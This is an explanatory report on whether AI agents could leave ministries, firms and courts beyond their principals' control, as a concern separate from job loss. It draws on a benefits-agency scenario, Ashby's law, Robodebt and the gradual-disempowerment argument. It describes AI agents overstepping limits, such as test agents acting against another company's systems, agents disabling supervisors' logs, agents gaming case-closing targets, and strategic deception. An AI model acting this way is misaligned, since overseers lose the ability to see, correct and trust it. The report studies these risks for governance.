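# Whether advanced AI could make institutions ungovernable, apart from its effects on work

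## The question and the terms it uses

Companies and public bodies have begun to delegate work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, using other software, with little human involvement. Some people who study the consequences worry about work, meaning lost jobs, lower wages and wealth concentrated among the systems' owners. Others worry about control, because they think the people entitled to direct a ministry, a company or a court could lose the practical ability to do so, even if nobody lost a job. Researchers disagree about whether the worry about control is sound, whether it is distinct from the worry about work, and which one governments should address first.

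Suppose a benefits agency employs two thousand caseworkers to decide claims for housing support, and over eighteen months it gives their casework to AI agents. The agents read the applications, write to claimants for missing papers, check tenancy and bank records, decide the claims and recover overpayments. The agency dismisses most of the caseworkers.

One observer asks whether the caseworkers will find other jobs, and at what pay, in towns where the agency was the largest office employer. The observer also asks who gets the money that used to go on their salaries.

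Another observer asks whether the minister can still control the agency. Suppose Parliament changes the rule for claimants with irregular earnings, and the minister passes the change on. In the old agency, managers would have trained the staff, and caseworkers who found the rule unworkable would have complained until someone senior heard. Now the instruction goes to a system of AI agents that settles thousands of claims a day. Can the minister find out whether the agents apply the rule as Parliament meant it, and can she make them do so if they don't? If she can't, can the agency go back to deciding claims by hand when the people who knew how have left?

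Giving the two thousand caseworkers generous redundancy terms, or keeping them all on full pay with other duties, would help them but would not change the minister's situation.

### What an AI agent does

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and neither does a program that passes every document through the same fixed steps.

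For a housing claim, the loop might begin with the model planning to confirm the rent and querying the tenancy register, which returns no entry. The model then drafts a letter asking the claimant for the lease, and the software sends it. Four days later a scanned lease arrives, with a rent figure that differs from the one on the form. The model has to plan again, and it could accept the lease, query the landlord, or pass the claim to a person. Nobody needs to have written down in advance what should happen at this point, which makes agents useful for casework but also makes their behaviour hard to list beforehand.

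The language model supplies only the planning and reasoning. The harness, a layer of ordinary software around the model, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The scaffold is a further layer that gives the model tools, such as a database connection or a memory. The harness matters most for control because the agency can build in approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person agrees to continue. The agency, not the model, determines how many checkpoints there are and whether the person at each one has time to review the action.

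Reid and colleagues use words from human life, such as "plan" and "negotiate", only to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying understanding or intent. In this sense, an agent plans when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

Literature reviews are a simple example of planning. In one design that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent splits a researcher's request into parts and assigns each to a subordinate agent, and the subordinates search in parallel. Agents do this kind of work best where mistakes are found quickly. Faulty code can fail a programmer's tests within seconds, and developers can train models on the results. In law, as Reid and colleagues point out, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work before anyone knows whether it is right, and in long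 plans early errors compound. Deciding benefit claims looks much more like law than programming.

Negotiating means exchanging offers and conditions with another party, or with that party's agent, until the two settle or break off. The agency's agent might negotiate a repayment schedule with a budgeting agent on a claimant's phone, and the agency would govern only its own side of that exchange. Companies are already building the technology for this. Google has developed one protocol, Agent2Agent, for messages between agents and another, Agent Payments, for the transactions that follow.

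An agent operates another system when it uses software to change something, such as a payments ledger, a cloud server or a case file. Agents do this through programming interfaces, or by reading a screen and clicking as a person would. Organisations already let agents develop code in software in live use, and in the summer of 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI used the same ability against parts of another company's systems.

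### Institutions, principals and two kinds of effect

In this report, an institution is an organisation or a lasting system of roles and rules through which people act together. Ministries, firms, courts and markets are all institutions, though markets are a less obvious case because nobody gives them orders. The people entitled to direct a market are the legislators and regulators who set its rules, and they have lost control of it if those rules no longer constrain what happens in it.

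A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, should be acting. Principals usually come in chains. The caseworker acts for the agency, the agency for the minister, the minister for Parliament, and Parliament for the voters. Instructions can get lost at every link, and political scientists and economists worried about this long before AI agents existed, because officials have their own interests and know things their superiors do not. Replacing the caseworkers with AI agents changes the last link. Whether this weakens the chain is an open question, because software does not get bored or take bribes, and it keeps logs. A budgeting agent on a claimant's phone, by contrast, has the claimant as its principal.

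Labour effects are changes in employment, wages, working conditions and bargaining power that AI causes. Distributional effects are changes in who receives income and wealth, including the split between labour (people paid for their work) and capital (people paid for what they own). The two often occur together, but either can be large while the other is small. If all the dismissed caseworkers found equally good jobs within a month, the labour effect would be small, but the money that had paid their salaries might go to the shareholders of a software supplier. If instead the agency kept its staff on the same pay and had them check the agents' decisions under a time limit, their working conditions would get worse but the distribution of income would hardly change.

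Institutional loss of control roughly means that a minister still has formal authority over an agency but can no longer use it to direct the agency, see what it does or correct it.

### Where the International AI Safety Report puts the two concerns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, gives governments a common reference point for both worries. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work of over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report synthesises evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

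Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control as a malfunction, along with everyday unreliability such as invented citations and faulty code. Labour market impacts are among the systemic risks, which they define as risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy.

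Classifying a risk as a malfunction implies that something is wrong with a machine, and that the remedy is to build, test or contain it better. A systemic risk can arise without any fault. Jobs, for example, can disappear because the machines work well. The minister's problem doesn't fit well under either heading, since her agents may be doing what somebody configured them to do, but at a speed and in a volume that nobody in the ministry can follow. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues say that their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. They discuss the passive kind, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for decisions, in part under risks to human autonomy. But that chapter is mainly about individuals, including their critical thinking, their tendency to trust automated advice and their attachment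 to AI companions. No chapter is devoted to how an institution could escape its principals' control while every component works.

Other classifications are possible. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, placed jobs under economic implications and loss of control under security, systems and environmental implications. It also treated AI agents as a separate governance problem, arguing that institutions designed to oversee static models are poorly suited to systems that can cause harm with no identifiable person in the loop. This problem is closer to the minister's question. On the economic side, the panel called distribution "the unresolved core question", so its report partly supports both observers of the benefits agency.

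In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, by which they meant severe scenarios where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Models at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratory experiments. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to demand attention, and some took even human extinction seriously.

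They judged that AI would probably automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and reported that economists disagreed about how this would affect labour. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI. Much of the disagreement was about whether AI will eventually perform nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people can. Economists can disagree about this forecast and still agree on every employment figure published so far.

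Both judgements rest on evidence published before December 2025, when coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By one measure cited by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, so the February verdict on capabilities was bound to become outdated quickly. It also predates the incidents of summer 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's brief of September 2026, treated those incidents as a real-world warning but did not estimate how probable a severe loss of control is. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, went further in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and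 a permissive environment had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

### Where the two concerns came from

The worry about control is about as old as the computer industry. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, attacked the common belief that a machine must remain "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy" because people made it (Wiener 1960, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*). In the previous century, the novelist Samuel Butler had imagined machines taking control of mankind, but Wiener argued that a machine need not be hostile to escape control. If it is fast, people may understand what it is doing too late for their criticism to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because the person beside it may not know when to press it. Wiener's example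 was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The worry about work is older still. The economist David Ricardo changed his mind in 1821 and argued that machinery could do workers lasting harm. Jean-Baptiste Say replied that displaced workers would find other jobs once markets adjusted. By the 1870s, rising prosperity across British society had persuaded most economists, though not followers of Karl Marx, that machinery did workers no lasting harm. Mass unemployment revived the question between the wars. In the 1930s John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment",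 but he called such unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Another debate in the United States in the 1960s ended much as the 1930s one had, with a large federal study that found displacement in the short run but no lasting technological unemployment. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, ten years before his warning about fast machines, Wiener had also predicted "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour.

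### The main camps

Bengio is now the most prominent of those who consider loss of control over AI systems the urgent problem. On 23 September 2026 he told the members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat". David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas hold a related view, called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation, whether or not any machine disobeys. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that AI is like earlier powerful technologies and that societies can govern it by similar means. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are most concerned with what AI does to workers and who receives the gains.

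All of these people contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Duvenaud, Douglas and Kapoor were in its writing group, and Acemoglu and Narayanan were senior advisers. They therefore had much the same evidence, and they differ largely in what they expect AI to become and what they think institutions can absorb. Their positions also overlap more than the labels suggest, since an economist who puts wages first can still think that the minister has a problem.

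## What it means for an institution to lose control

Whether the minister has lost control of the benefits agency depends on what control requires. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even long discussions of AI loss of control rarely establish what control is, so it is unclear what people would lose. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that will happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and those that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery.

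On this definition, people have control if they can get done what they intend, even if they don't command every machine involved. A minister could keep control of housing support while understanding little about the AI agents that deliver it, as long as she can choose its aims and the right people get paid. She could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if forged applications overwhelmed the agency.

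Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal judge what is plausible and what is reliable. This is a problem for institutions, because a minister who stopped asking for anything her agents couldn't deliver would still count as in control. Their definition also applies to anyone who pursues goals, whether or not they have a right to. A stricter definition avoids both problems. Institutional loss of control is a lasting state in which the people entitled to direct an institution can no longer set its goals, find out what it does or correct it. The goals that matter are the ones these people have a right to set, even if the software is poorly suited to them.

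### Setting goals and acting on them

According to Chin and colleagues, control requires the ability to set and reset goals, sub-goals that serve the main ones, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

Goal-setting fails most plainly when the people who should choose can't meet or can't agree. A parliament that can't meet during a pandemic still exists but passes no laws. AI is more likely to interfere with later changes to a goal. An organisation that has paid heavily for a system built around one aim may be reluctant to alter it, and if the system runs the whole process, there may be no practical way to do so. If the agency's supplier quotes a year and twenty million pounds to reconfigure the agents for Parliament's new rule on irregular earnings, and the minister lets the matter drop, the new rule stays on the statute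 book while the agents keep deciding claims under the old one.

An institution pursuing a goal has to observe what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then check what its action changed. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app. It cuts routes that look empty, and older passengers, who seldom use the app, lose their buses. The benefits agency could make the same mistake if it judged its agents by how many of their decisions are overturned on appeal, since many people it wrongly refuses will never appeal.

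An institution can have good information and still make a bad decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk that a rubber seal would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and launched anyway. A good decision can also arrive too late. If the agents settle four thousand claims a day and a correction takes ten working days to reach them, they will settle forty thousand claims before it arrives.

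### Ashby's law

An institution can run this loop well and still lack the capacity to cope. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this capacity requisite variety and showed that a shortage of it sets a limit that skill cannot overcome.

Suppose housing claims come in 64 equally common kinds and the agency has 8 possible responses. Suppose also that the same response to two different kinds of claim always leads to two different outcomes, as when a standard payment covers one family's rent but leaves another family short. At least one response has to serve 8 or more kinds of claim, and those will all end differently, so there will be at least 8 different outcomes however the agency matches responses to claims. If Parliament wants one particular outcome for everybody, each response can produce it for only one kind of claim, so at most 8 of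 the 64 kinds can end as Parliament wants.

The general law is

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

where disturbances are the different situations that the institution has to deal with. H is entropy, which measures variety in bits and allows for some kinds being more common than others. For n equally likely kinds it equals the base-2 logarithm of n. The 64 kinds of case therefore carry 6 bits and the 8 responses carry at most 3, which leaves at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits in the outcomes, or at least 8 kinds.

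The law assumes that, for a given response, outcomes vary at least as much as disturbances do. Writing D for disturbances, R for responses and O for outcomes, the proof is one line:

H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(D given R) ≤ H(R) + H(O given R) ≤ H(R) + H(O)

The first step holds because learning the response removes at most H(R) bits of uncertainty about the case. The middle step is the assumption. The last step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, make the outcome harder to predict.

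In real offices the assumption often fails, since one standard letter can settle many kinds of case equally well. If each response brought eight kinds of case to the same good outcome, eight responses would be enough for all 64. Ashby's law also gives only the minimum number of responses needed, and an agency with plenty of responses still has to recognise which kind of case it has. The formula gives the number of different outcomes, not their quality, so all eight might be tolerable. The law alone therefore doesn't show that a minister with a small office must lose control of an agency with thousands of agents. Whether she does depends on how many situations need different treatment from her.

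Chin and colleagues distinguish what an institution could do from what it will do in practice, and only the second counts towards requisite variety. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy even though it had working aircraft of its own.

AI can increase variety on both sides of the inequality. AI agents could give the agency far more possible responses, such as a repayment plan designed around each claimant's circumstances. But people outside the agency can use AI too. Chin and colleagues point to courts and research journals dealing with large volumes of AI-generated evidence and submissions. An office that can easily answer one freedom of information request may miss its legal deadlines if a thousand arrive at once.

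### Sub-goals that work against each other

Large institutions divide their goals among departments, managers and, increasingly, AI agents. An institution stays in control only if meeting these smaller goals helps to meet its overall goals. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of additional accounts that customers opened, and staff opened fake ones. Two managers at the same firm can also undo each other's work if one keeps dismissing people to cut costs while the other keeps hiring to raise output. In the benefits agency, designers might give the agents a target for closing cases quickly, which the agents could meet by asking for so many documents that claimants give up.

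Tighter rules can keep agents aligned, but they reduce the variety of their responses. A delivery company that fixed every detail of its drivers' routes would have well-aligned drivers who couldn't get round a closed road. Similarly, the more narrowly the minister confines the agents, the fewer unusual claims they can handle properly.

### Kinds and degrees of loss

An agent that disabled the log its supervisors read would be an example of active loss of control. The minister's difficulty is passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can't take them back in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which attributed passive loss of control to pressures such as competition and strong trust in AI decisions.

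Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence only for active loss of control, specifically to AI systems that seek power. They rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication on whether each test measured what it claimed to measure and whether the results would carry over to real use. They judged this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limitations. This rating grades the evidence and is not a probability. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not take into account the incidents of summer 2026. It also does not apply to passive loss of control, which depends on what a ministry can no longer do and cannot be detected by testing a model alone.

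Control also differs from alignment. An AI system is aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system perfectly aligned with its developer will remain controllable, but they take the developer's point of view. If the supplier wants to keep its costs down and the ministry wants difficult claims investigated, agents perfectly aligned with the supplier could still be outside the minister's control.

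*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts harmful events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how much, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A deviation is a harmful event that people can contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

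Stix and colleagues of Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They set the upper limit of the category they call deviation at about $1.4 billion, a 2011 US government threshold for nationally significant cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. Lacking better data, they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph, which leaves no place for a loss that does modest damage but that nobody can reverse. If an agency wrongly refused a few hundred people a month, and no one could discover why or stop it, the cost would class this as a deviation even if the refusals never ended. Stix and colleagues excluded the disempowerment of humanity because they thought it too uncertain for their method.

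Official definitions also differ on whether a loss of control must be lasting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this would cover a coding system that deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the same event.

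### Incompetence, capture and delegation

A badly run institution can still be under control. If caseworkers misapply a rule because nobody trained them, the minister can find out, have them trained and watch the errors decline. Incompetence becomes loss of control only when such remedies stop working.

Capture is harder to separate from loss of control. If a few senior officials, or the executives of the software supplier, run the agency for their own benefit, the minister and Parliament have lost control of the agency, and the definition of institutional loss of control, read literally, covers their situation. But somebody can still set the agency's goals and correct it, so a prosecution or a new contract could return that power to its rightful holders. Where no group of people can direct the institution, removing the wrong people would not restore control. Because the two problems need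 different remedies, it is useful to keep the term "capture" for the first. Capture can also lead to loss of control, since a clique that relies on AI agents to run the agency may eventually be unable to direct them either.

An institution keeps control when it delegates work in the ordinary way. A delivery company doesn't tell its drivers how to take each corner, and Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog's help. They also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that keeping control at a high level can require giving some up lower down. Even in the old agency, the minister never decided individual claims herself. This was delegation because she could take the work back or give it to someone else without more expense or disruption than the ministry could bear.

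### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts calculated by an unlawful method. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used no advanced AI. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement to benefits depended on what the person actually earned in each one. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The department demanded money back unless the person could produce old payslips or bank records.

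Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the proposal put to Cabinet left out the need to change the law. From 2017 an administrative tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method, and the tribunal did not publish those decisions. When a claimant named Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero. In November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, invalid, the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone. Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, when he approved a class action settlement in 2021.

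Whether this was a loss of control depends on whose control we mean. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Ministers wanted the department to recover money, and it did. But Parliament had passed a law that required the department to assess people's actual earnings, and for more than four years the department did something else without Parliament finding out.

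Robodebt was a grave failure of control, but even for Parliament the loss was not lasting, because correction was still possible. A claimant with a legal aid lawyer could still go to court, and the government gave way when she did. The case suggests that a loss of control should count as lasting when the ordinary means of correction have stopped working, regardless of how many years have passed.

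The scheme could be corrected because the department applied one formula to everybody, so one court case was enough to discredit all of it, and because the royal commission could later question the officials who had written the emails. AI agents that weigh each claim separately might have no single formula for a court to reject. But they could also leave a complete record of every decision, which might have exposed the averaging years earlier. A ministry that wants to remain correctable would have to require such records and make sure that people outside it can read them.

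### Handing over decisions by consent

Nobody asked Robodebt's victims whether they agreed. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever willingly give up decisions.

The dispute began on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report on views inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really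 want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined AI systems distributing resources to people as one possible future economy. The blog essay *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that he presented the idea with deep uncertainty, but objects that it turns AI systems into parents who reward and punish humanity.

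Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026), he opposes AI governing society but often supports AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops its own successors without adequate human supervision. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

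Rival executives had already opposed the view that Mills described. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Wang was more worried about ability than consent, because systems that create their successors without human help could outrun people's capacity to steer them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported Amodei's reply that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without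 actually doing anything different in their products". The dispute spread beyond the AI companies, and Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned in TIME that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

None of these executives publicly defends giving up political authority for good. They differ over which decisions fall under that authority, and Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task doesn't settle the question. Deciding a housing claim is a limited task that an agent can complete, but it is also an exercise of state power over a citizen, and a few hundred thousand such decisions amount to a housing policy. His rivals' talk of keeping people in control doesn't resolve this case either.

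Under the definition, control includes the ability to reset goals, so people who hand over decisions have delegated them only if they can take them back. Otherwise they have lost control, even if they chose to hand the decisions over. Their consent may make the handover legitimate, but it doesn't restore their ability to reset goals.

The definition still misses one case, in which a parliament lawfully transfers the right to decide and so leaves no entitled people for the definition to protect. Covering this case requires the moral premise that today's voters may not give away later voters' right to decide, just as many people think an electorate may not vote to abolish elections. Someone who expects AI to govern much better than people do could reject this premise, arguing that later voters would be better off. Amodei's public position supports the premise, since he holds that society should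 never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security.

Much of what looks like consent may be resignation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He thought people in the industry accepted this because it seemed inevitable to them, not because they thought it was good, and he urged his listeners to reject it (*The Harvard Crimson*, "OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects 'Silent Consensus' That AI Will Sideline Humans," 2026). Passive loss of control does not require even resignation, since nobody has to decide on the gradual process that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes.

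### A danger older than AI

Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for losing control has long existed, and that AI systems far below superintelligence can cause such a loss. They also discuss theorists who deny that anyone outside a political system can command it at all, which would mean there was never any control to lose. Chin and colleagues answer that people can steer towards what they want in some situations and not in others, whatever one calls the steering. The Robodebt case supports this answer, since the same department was beyond correction in practice in 2018 but stopped using averaging alone in 2019.

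If they are right, researchers can study the problem without waiting for superintelligence, and appeal courts, auditors and public inquiries are already partial remedies for it. But it also becomes harder to blame AI. A minister with two thousand caseworkers never knew most of what they did, and some of them misapplied the law for years. No minister has ever had perfect control, so the fair comparison for her AI agents is with those caseworkers. AI makes the agency less governable only if failures become more common, spread further before anyone notices, or become harder to reverse than before.

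## Whether losing jobs and losing control are separate problems

The benefits agency dismissed its caseworkers, and its minister may also have lost control of the agency. Either could have happened without the other. We can compare the combinations by imagining four rich countries, each with many AI agents.

In one scenario, people keep both their jobs and their control of government. AI agents draft letters, check accounts and read scans, while accountants, nurses and caseworkers spend more time on the rest of their work. A month after parliament changes a benefit rule, auditors sample the agents' decisions, and the ministry corrects any agents that still apply the old rule.

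In another scenario, most paid work has gone but elections still matter. Parliament taxes the companies that own the data centres and pays every adult an allowance. It set the allowance too low at first, and people in towns that had depended on call centres and insurance offices became poor and bitter. Voters threw the government out, and the new one raised the allowance by a third within a year, though many people still miss their work.

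A country could lose control of its institutions even with 4 per cent unemployment and rising wages. In this hypothetical country, people still sell, teach and nurse, but AI agents that deal mainly with one another run the ministries, banks and courts. Officials still go to the office, but they approve what the agents propose because they have no means of checking it. Parliament has voted twice to stop landlords' AI agents from sharing tenants' payment histories. The ministry issued the instructions, but the sharing continues, and nobody can find out which system is responsible.

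In the last country, people have lost both their jobs and control. They live on a generous allowance, which a network of agents calculates. Parliament voted to pay more to the parents of disabled children, but the agents' other targets cancelled out the increase, and the ministers gave up after three attempts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could destroy or permanently disempower civilisation, includes outcomes like this, in which people stay numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but lose their influence. It counts the disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of recovering that influence.

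Job loss and loss of control are therefore different harms, since a society can suffer one without the other. But one might still cause the other, just as smoking causes lung disease even though some heavy smokers have healthy lungs. The country with an allowance and working elections might stay as it is for a century, or its voters might lose control of their government within a generation because it no longer needs anything from them.

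### The gradual disempowerment argument

The best-known case for the more pessimistic prediction is *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version of a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Its argument has four premises.

The paper begins with why institutions serve people. People control institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But they also take part in them, and needing that participation keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its population healthy and literate, even if no voter demands it. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

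Most households earn the money they spend by working, so their work also gives them much of their influence over what companies produce. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and household consumption makes up a little over two thirds of GDP.

The next premise is that AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Kulveit and colleagues think steady improvement in AI would be enough to cause this, without any AI system seeking power. An organisation that kept its people for sentimental reasons would lose ground to rivals that replaced theirs with AI.

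According to the third premise, institutions that can manage without people have less incentive to serve them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, for example, gains little by running good schools. People's explicit controls over institutions also weaken. People without wages have less to spend, and legislators who rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones may not know what they are voting for.

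The last premise is that failures in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, so the state does not correct the economy and public anger does not correct the state. Suppose companies save money by removing human reviewers. They can spend some of it on campaigns that portray human review as waste, and voters who already take most of their advice from AI may find the campaigns convincing. The legislature then drops the legal requirement for review, and the companies save more. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence over society and be unable, in practice, to regain it.

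People could lose economic power without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of economic power shrinks while their wealth may still grow, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs. In an economy that produces 100 units, households might consume 68. If output grew tenfold while their share fell to 10 per cent, they would consume 100 units, almost half as much again as before, but nine tenths of output would serve somebody or something else. Relative disempowerment could later become absolute, for instance if the owners of data centres outbid households for land and electricity.

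If all four premises hold, losing work is one way of losing control. In the country with an allowance and working elections, the elections would then probably lose their effect gradually. A government that treated jobs and control as unrelated would overlook this risk.

### Whether people's work would stop mattering

Economists disagree about whether advanced AI would make human labour nearly worthless. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) reports that in every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income. This prediction could be wrong if human labour is a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer.

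*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay from January 2025, points out that labour's share has been roughly constant for over 200 years, despite much automation. Whether it stays constant depends largely on how easily firms can replace workers with capital, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model,

capital's income ÷ labour's income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

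where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour 60, and then the amount of capital per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of capital's income to labour's halves, and capital's share falls to 25 per cent. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.41, and capital's share rises to about 49 per cent.

Most estimates of σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labor, are well below 1, according to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a newsletter about the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the owners of capital will take a growing share of income. Past accumulation of capital has therefore tended to correct itself. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will make it much easier to replace labor with capital. The old estimates cannot refute this argument, because they are based on machines that needed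 people to operate them.

Labour's share of income is an imperfect guide to its political importance. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on work and power, argues that workers can in effect veto a political order by withdrawing their contribution to it. If half the population earned good wages as musicians, carers and restaurant staff, labour's share could stay high, but a general strike would not stop the power stations, the tax office or the army. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on whether the government could function without its people, which in turn depends on the kind of work they do.

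It is also uncertain how much of people's political power came from their usefulness. *Is democracy a fad?* notes that nearly all states were dictatorships until the past couple of centuries, and that democracy in ancient Greece receded after only a couple of centuries. If some popular theories of democratisation are right, widespread automation would undo the economic changes that allowed democracy to spread. Duvenaud took a similar view in his interview with Wiblin, crediting democracy to competition between countries, in which educating ordinary people and giving them the vote made a country stronger militarily and economically.

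*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 blog post, argues that people without economic leverage would depend on the kindness of whoever owned the AI. One commenter disagreed, replying that states collect taxes by threatening force, not by appealing to kindness, and that voters would keep formal power over the state. The commenter also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour receives 60 per cent of income rather than none. But the commenter conceded that the possibility of revolts and coups, and the need to involve many people in government, now act as informal checks, and that societies would have to replace them with formal ones.

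### Countries that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money from a source that needs few workers, such as oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these states to predict how governments and companies would behave if AI did most of the work. Drago and Laine assume that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. Oil income removes much of the financial reason, since building a school does not increase oil production.

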